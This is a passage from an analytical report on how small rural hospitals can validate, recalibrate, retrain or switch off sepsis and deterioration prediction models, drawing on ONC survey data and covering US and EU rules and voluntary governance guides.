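With a = −1 and b = 0.7, a prediction of 40% falls to 22%, while a prediction of 1% rises to 1.5%. The ranking still stays the same as long as b is positive. The hospital now has to estimate both a and b. The slope, b, depends heavily on the few patients with high scores, so a year of cases at a small hospital may give an unreliable estimate.

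Both corrections can undo a model's success. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop shock only 12% of the time because staff respond to the alerts. A correction would lower their predicted risk to 12%. If that put them below the alert threshold, the alerts would stop and the cases of shock would return. A hospital should use data from a silent period if it has any, or at least check how staff responded to the alerts before it lowers the predicted risks.

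### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining can improve how the model ranks patients by risk, which simpler corrections can't, but it needs far more data. The 25-bed hospital would need more than three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends, and by then the oldest would be out of date. With only 100 septic patients, a model with dozens of inputs can easily learn patterns that arose by chance. If the hospital saw five transplant patients in a year and none developed sepsis, the retrained model might treat a transplant as lowering the risk of sepsis.

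Retraining with other hospitals' data is usually safer. In Toronto, training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, though the gain at the community hospitals was uncertain. Models also transferred better from academic to community hospitals than in the other direction.

Even a large hospital can damage a model by retraining it on patients whose care the model has already changed. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with intensive care records. They trained a model to predict deaths, assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, relabelled those patients as survivors and retrained the model. The retrained model therefore learned to rate some very ill patients as low risk. After one round of retraining, its AUROC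 was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if the model had not affected care. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 27% instead of 44%.

The simulation probably overstates the harm in some hospitals. It also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them, which adds deaths that no model could easily predict. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that, in the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care the model had changed, and flagging those patients for the model, but neither fully repaired the loss. Both remedies also require a record of how staff responded to each alert.

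One model can also spoil the data for another. In a second simulation, a model helped staff prevent kidney injury and some of the deaths that follow it, and a mortality model trained on the later records was less accurate. A hospital that runs both sepsis and deterioration alerts could have the same problem.

The hospital needs to set a new threshold after any retraining. In the simulation, sensitivity and specificity swung widely from one update to the next when the threshold came from earlier data. The hospital should also run the new version silently beside the old one before switching, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

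### Switching a model off

Withdrawing a model requires no data, and it should be the first response in an emergency. A hospital should pause alerts if a key input has failed, if staff get more alerts than they can check, or if they no longer respond to them. It should also withdraw a model that needs retraining if it has too few cases to retrain it and no partner to supply more.

Few hospitals seem to plan for a model getting worse. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models in clinical use often had no updating strategy. A plan can be short. It names someone who may switch off the alerts at any hour and the method that replaces them, such as NEWS on paper. The hospital must also tell staff as soon as the alerts stop, or a nurse may assume from the silence that patients are doing well.

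## Who checks models at small hospitals, and what rules and help exist?

Testing and monitoring take staff time, and the hospitals with the fewest staff report doing the least of both. In its 2024 survey, ONC asked hospitals with predictive models what share of those models they had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". The table shows the percentage of hospitals that answered "all" or "most", and includes 2023 figures for evaluations of accuracy.

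| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| System member | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Leading record vendor's customers | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
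| Other vendors' customers | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Checking for accuracy became more common in 2024, but not at the hospitals that already did the least. The gap between critical access hospitals and the rest grew from 4 percentage points to 15, and the gap between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 to 35. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so the drop in their rate of checking from 44% to 41% could easily be due to chance, but the widening gaps are probably real. If the proportions hold nationally, roughly 280 critical access hospitals use predictive models and can't say they have checked most of those models for accuracy.

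Among all hospitals with predictive models, 82% said they had checked at least a few for accuracy, 15% answered "don't know", and about 3% reported checking none. The respondent is supposed to be the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alert, the nurses who respond to it probably don't know either.

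A positive answer doesn't show how good the check was. It could mean a six-month silent evaluation in which a nurse read every septic patient's chart, or an analyst running one report on old data. Because the question includes the words "or health system", a 25-bed hospital can truthfully answer "all" if its system's headquarters tested the models on pooled data from 20 hospitals, even if that data included only a handful of the small hospital's septic patients. For-profit hospitals' figures for accuracy, bias and monitoring were nearly the same (83%, 83% and 81%), perhaps because some chains' head offices answered for all their hospitals.

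About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%). At a small hospital, the same few people may sit on the committee and head the departments.

### Why hospitals skip the check

A 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analyzed the 2023 survey. Hospitals were more likely to test models on their own patients if they had built some of the models themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers think hospitals with self-developed models test more because building and testing a model take similar skills. As a result, testing is least common at the hospitals that need it most,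 those relying on models that someone else built for other patients.

Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to report testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and her colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly assume administrative tools are low-risk. If a clinic double-books patients who a model predicts will miss appointments, for instance, people who depend on a rural bus may wait longest.

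The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong's team suggest for skipping the check: cost, underestimating the possible harm, a lack of technical skills, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. The survey didn't ask hospitals for their reasons, so these are informed guesses. The right remedy depends on the reason, since a grant would help a hospital that can't afford an analyst, but not one whose managers think the vendor's test is enough.

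### When an alert counts as a medical device

Managers are largely right that nobody requires a local test. No US federal rule specifically requires a hospital to measure how many of its own septic patients a model catches. Existing rules cover the product, the information that comes with it, and discrimination.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. A tool that lists the guidelines relevant to a patient's diabetes can meet this condition. A sepsis alarm is less likely to meet it, because a nurse may have minutes to respond and can't retrace hundreds of small decision trees. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed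 sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. The agency relaxed its guidance in January 2026, mainly for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

Many decision-support tools inside record systems have no FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out. A hospital can ask its vendor whether the FDA has authorised a particular model and, if so, for which patients. Authorisation means someone outside the company has examined the evidence, but it doesn't replace a local test, because the evidence comes from other hospitals.

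If a model does count as a device, the hospital must also report deaths that the device may have caused or contributed to, and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. This is difficult when an alert fails to appear, because staff may not realise that a model was supposed to warn them.

### The end of the federal model card

Until late 2026, hospitals had a more practical source of information, the AI model card. ONC (2024) revised its standards for certified record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of this software had to give users a model card with 31 facts about the tool. These included who had developed and funded it, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it had performed in tests and how the vendor would maintain it. The vendor also had to manage the tool's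 risks.

Covington (2026), a law firm, explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a model separately was not guaranteed the same facts. But nine in ten critical access hospitals with predictive models get at least some of them from their record vendor, so the rule covered the models that small hospitals use most.

Both duties end on December 28, 2026, when a new rule called HTI-5 takes effect. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but ONC kept its plan to drop the model cards.

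ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects ONC's whole rule, of which the model cards are one part, to save $1.55 billion. The text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that vendors will have more time for their customers' specific needs and that more competition will give hospitals more choice. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters argued the cards were meant for the people who buy software and oversee its safety, not for clinicians at the bedside.

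The commenters have the better argument about who needs the information. A list of training hospitals is useful to someone deciding whether to install the model, but not to a nurse treating a patient. If the card shows that the vendor trained and tested a sepsis model at three large teaching hospitals, a 25-bed hospital knows that it can't rely on the reported accuracy. ONC is right, however, that evidence of benefit is thin. Its survey figures on testing come from April to September 2024, before the duty began, so they can't show whether the cards led hospitals to test more. A card also can't reveal many of the faults that matter locally, such as a laboratory that sends blood counts too late at night.

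The rule ends the vendor's duty to provide the information, but a hospital can keep what it already has. Before December 28, a small hospital should save the card for every model it runs, because afterwards it may have to negotiate for the same information. The saved card will become outdated once the vendor changes the model.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. This is sound advice for a large hospital system, but the National Rural Health Association (2026) warns that rural hospitals often lack the bargaining power to examine how a vendor trains its models or to make the vendor accept liability. Small hospitals would have a better chance if they negotiated together, perhaps through their state association.

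### Discrimination, and Europe's rules for users

The federal nondiscrimination rule applies directly to hospitals that receive federal money, as nearly all do. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. The rule covers paper scores as well as software. A sepsis model that uses age falls under it, but the standard NEWS score has none of the listed inputs because it uses only vital signs and oxygen treatment.

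What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, so the government should expect less from a 25-bed hospital than from a university centre. But even a small hospital needs to know a model's inputs, and the model card was the easiest place to find them. The rule also doesn't address overall accuracy, so a model that misses 60% of septic patients in every group could comply.

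The European Union's AI Act divides the duties more explicitly. AI that is part of a medical device is "high-risk" if the device needs approval from an outside body. The supplier must manage the AI's risks, document its training data and monitor it after sale. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must also make sure any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative, which comes close to requiring the checks for blank fields and wrong units. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed delaying them by another year.

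| Rule | What the vendor must do | What the hospital must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Get FDA authorisation where the law requires it, and report serious problems | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device | In force, but many alerts in record systems have had no FDA review |
| US certification of record software | Disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool and manage its risks | Nothing | These duties end on December 28 |
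| US nondiscrimination rule | Nothing directly | Identify tools that use protected characteristics and reduce the risk of discrimination | In force |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Manage risks, document data and monitor the product | Oversee the system, check inputs under its control, keep logs and report incidents | Not yet in force for medical devices |

States have added their own rules, but most don't address whether a model works at a particular hospital. *Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025), a policy paper for the National Rural Health Association, describes two California laws. One requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages, and the other requires a doctor to make the final decision when an insurer judges whether care is necessary. Following either law would not show a hospital whether its sepsis alert works. The paper adds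 that few states have considered rural hospitals' shortages of staff and equipment when writing such rules.

### Guides for hospitals without data scientists

Several organisations have published voluntary guides. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued one in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration led from Duke, divides adopting an AI tool into eight decisions. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* is the guide aimed most directly at rural hospitals. It combines seven recommendations with a discussion among rural hospital leaders from early 2026.

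| Guide | What it asks for | What a hospital without data scientists could do | Where it would need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Governance, privacy and security, bias assessment, monitoring, training and confidential reports of safety events | Put someone in charge, train staff and report failures | Assessing bias and interpreting small changes in accuracy |
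| Health AI Partnership | Eight decisions, from choosing a problem to updating or withdrawing the tool | Decide what problem to solve, who responds to an alert and when to switch it off | Measuring accuracy before launch |
| American Hospital Association | A mixed team, questions for vendors, a pilot, staff education and yearly revalidation | Run a pilot on one ward and ask how the vendor trained the model | Judging whether the model suits local patients and revalidating it |

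The guides agree on most points, and a small hospital could use any of them for the organisational work. Measuring a model's performance is harder. The American Hospital Association's guide recommends revalidating every AI tool each year, but a 25-bed hospital sees too few septic patients in a year to measure sensitivity precisely. A drop from 60 of 100 cases caught one year to 52 of 100 the next could easily be chance. Staff would learn more from a yearly review of inputs, alert counts, response times and missed cases.

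Practice varies widely even among the hospitals in the discussion. Schneck Medical Center in Indiana sorts its AI tools by risk, puts anything that directly affects patient care in the highest-risk category and revalidates every tool annually. Winona Health in Minnesota had only recently written its first AI policy and had no separate structure for overseeing AI. At Iowa Specialty Hospital, oversight sat mostly with the cybersecurity team, and its chief executive said the hospital was "essentially at square one" on policies and procedures. These hospitals' leaders had agreed to discuss AI governance in public, so the typical rural hospital may well have done less, and the moderator thought many were two years behind.

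Microsoft, which sells AI products to hospitals, sponsored the guide, and one of its employees took part in the discussion. The guide generally favors adopting AI, and Microsoft's involvement is a reason for caution about that view. But much of the advice would make things harder for vendors, such as testing their claims rigorously and expanding a tool only after a pilot. Gratia Pitcher of Essentia Health, a largely rural system based in Minnesota, says that vendors' polished products often don't perform as well as they appear to.

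One participant, Aaron Grigg of Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon, called a standard "AI nutritional label" one of the best ideas he had seen. Federal rules at the time already required something very similar. His remark may mean that the model cards were not reaching the people they could have helped. That would support ONC's claim that few people used them, but it would also suggest that better publicity might have been an alternative to removing them.

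No controlled study seems to have compared hospitals that follow one of these guides with hospitals that don't, so nobody knows whether the guides make patients safer. Simply comparing the two groups would prove little, because hospitals that choose to follow a guide probably have more money and staff. A fairer test would introduce a guide at groups of hospitals in random order, as the Saudi trial did with its sepsis alert on different wards. Researchers could then count needless checks and septic patients who received no useful warning. Until someone does this, the guides can be judged only by common sense, which supports a rule about who may switch off an alert fairly strongly and a new committee less so.

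### Relying on a larger hospital

Some small hospitals get their record system from a larger one, under an arrangement that Epic calls Community Connect. The larger hospital, or host, installs and maintains the software and often assesses new tools. Amy McDaniel, chief executive of Iowa Specialty Hospital, says her hospital benefits from the University of Iowa's oversight and vendor evaluations, according to the American Hospital Association. For a hospital without an analyst, relying on the host may be the most realistic way to get a model statistically tested.

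The arrangement also means that the small hospital doesn't fully control the models it uses. Grande Ronde is a Community Connect site too, and Grigg says its host sometimes introduces tools without asking for its views, while Grande Ronde may need the host's approval for a tool it wants. McDaniel says that Epic often tries new features at Iowa Specialty first because a small hospital can move quickly, and the larger system adopts them once the problems have been fixed. That gives a small hospital some influence over the product, but trying a risk model this way would also expose the patients of a hospital with few staff to the earliest faults.

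A host that pools test results across hospitals can also miss a failure at a small one. If a small hospital supplies only 3% of the septic patients, and the model catches 40% of them but 60% of those elsewhere, the pooled sensitivity is 59.4%. The host should therefore report each hospital's results separately. The agreement between the two hospitals should also require the host to give notice before it changes a model or threshold, and let the small hospital pause an alert on its own wards.

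The host saves the small hospitals much duplicated work. Suppose a local test takes 200 hours, 150 of them spent writing code and checking definitions shared by every hospital on the same record system. Ten hospitals working alone would spend 2,000 hours. If the host did the shared part once and each hospital spent 50 hours checking its own inputs and charts, the total would be 650 hours. Independent hospitals could save similar amounts of time through a network if they used the same record software and someone paid for the shared 150 hours.

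### Who should check, and who should pay

In February 2026, the National Rural Health Association asked the federal health department for enforceable standards on validating and monitoring AI, which would also cover decision-support tools outside the FDA's remit. It wanted vendors to be required to validate tools on patients representative of rural areas before large-scale use. It also requested national datasets that include rural patients, rural centres of excellence to test AI in practice, and explicit Medicare and Medicaid payment for AI-supported services. In June, according to Olsen (2026) in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, officials said the health sector had asked for support with governance and with evaluating AI tools. The final rule in October instead removed the main federal disclosure requirement for predictive models in record systems.

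Required rural validation is the most useful of these requests, because a vendor can easily run a study that a single small hospital can't. A vendor with ten critical access hospitals as customers could collect within months as many cases as one of them would see in nearly four years. It already has its software installed there and knows how its model works. If the study cost $50,000 per hospital, the total would be $500,000. Even if the vendor passed on the full cost to 200 small customers, each would pay $2,500.

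However, a vendor has an interest in a good result. Epic reported much better performance for version 1 of its sepsis model than outside researchers found, partly because it had chosen an easier definition of sepsis. A rural validation study would therefore need a definition of sepsis fixed in advance, separate results for each hospital, and someone outside the company to check the analysis.

Shared assurance laboratories could supply that independence. In 2024, people involved in the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of them, which would test models on data from many hospitals and publish the results. Critics worried that the large health systems and technology companies in the coalition would be judging their competitors' products. How useful a laboratory was to a small hospital would also depend on whose records it held. One that used only a teaching hospital's records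 would repeat the vendors' mistake. Even a laboratory with good rural data could not tell a hospital whether its own oxygen field is blank or whether anyone there answers alerts at night.

Medicare's trial of AI in insurance decisions shows what government checks can find. Private companies in the trial use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, according to records obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Deciding on payment is very different from detecting sepsis, but the records show how much a regulator can learn by asking for results as well as descriptions.

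Added demands could leave small hospitals without useful tools. A vendor that must run a rural study before selling a model might decide that small hospitals aren't worth the effort, and a hospital that can't manage the required paperwork might give up AI altogether. Grigg also warns that clinicians will use unapproved tools on their own if official approval is slow. This is a serious concern with chatbots and note-taking software, which a doctor can open on a phone, but less so with sepsis scores, which a nurse can't install in the hospital's records system by herself.

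How much a hospital would lose by going without an AI tool also depends on the tool. In place of a vendor's deterioration score, it can use NEWS, which did better than Epic's index at all seven Yale New Haven campuses, but it may have no specialist to replace a tool that reads eye photographs. Evidence requirements should therefore be stricter where a safe alternative exists and where a false alarm could lead to needless treatment or a long transfer. Putting most of the burden on vendors would also limit the harm to small hospitals, which could focus on checking inputs, alerts and responses.

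Huang and colleagues recommend that funding for AI systems depend on following national and state guidelines, sharing data and showing evidence that the tools work. This would encourage better evidence if it applied to vendors, but if it applied to hospitals, those without an analyst could lose the money they need to hire one. The paper also recommends that states require independent validation for rural use before Medicaid pays for a tool. That is a better condition, but it would miss many risk models, such as sepsis alerts, because most hospitals don't bill for them separately.

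The National Rural Health Association also wants the government to consider legal protection for clinicians and hospitals that appropriately rely on certified AI. That would reassure a doctor who follows an alert in good faith. But certification will soon require no disclosure about predictive models, so it would be weak grounds for protection. Legal protection could also remove a reason for hospitals to test models, unless they had to show they had done some local checks.

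The federal Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over five years, and Huang and colleagues want states to spend part of it on modernising technology and preparing for AI. Laura Kreofsky of Microsoft says this funding has made "every vendor interested in rural markets", which she thinks gives rural hospitals a rare chance to insist on models built for them. Microsoft is one of those vendors, and the money will attract companies with poor products as well as good ones. But a state that pays for dozens of hospitals at once can demand that vendors supply performance results from small hospitals, model cards and notice of updates, which no single 25-bed hospital could get.

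States could also pay for people instead of software, because funding only new tools would give hospitals more models to check and nobody to check them. Two analysts and a nurse shared by 20 critical access hospitals could write the common code, compare alert counts each month and help read the charts of missed patients. Medicare pays critical access hospitals according to their costs, so it should cover part of each hospital's share of these salaries, in proportion to its Medicare patients. A grant could fund the first years, while hospitals find out whether the shared team avoids enough duplicated work to justify its cost.
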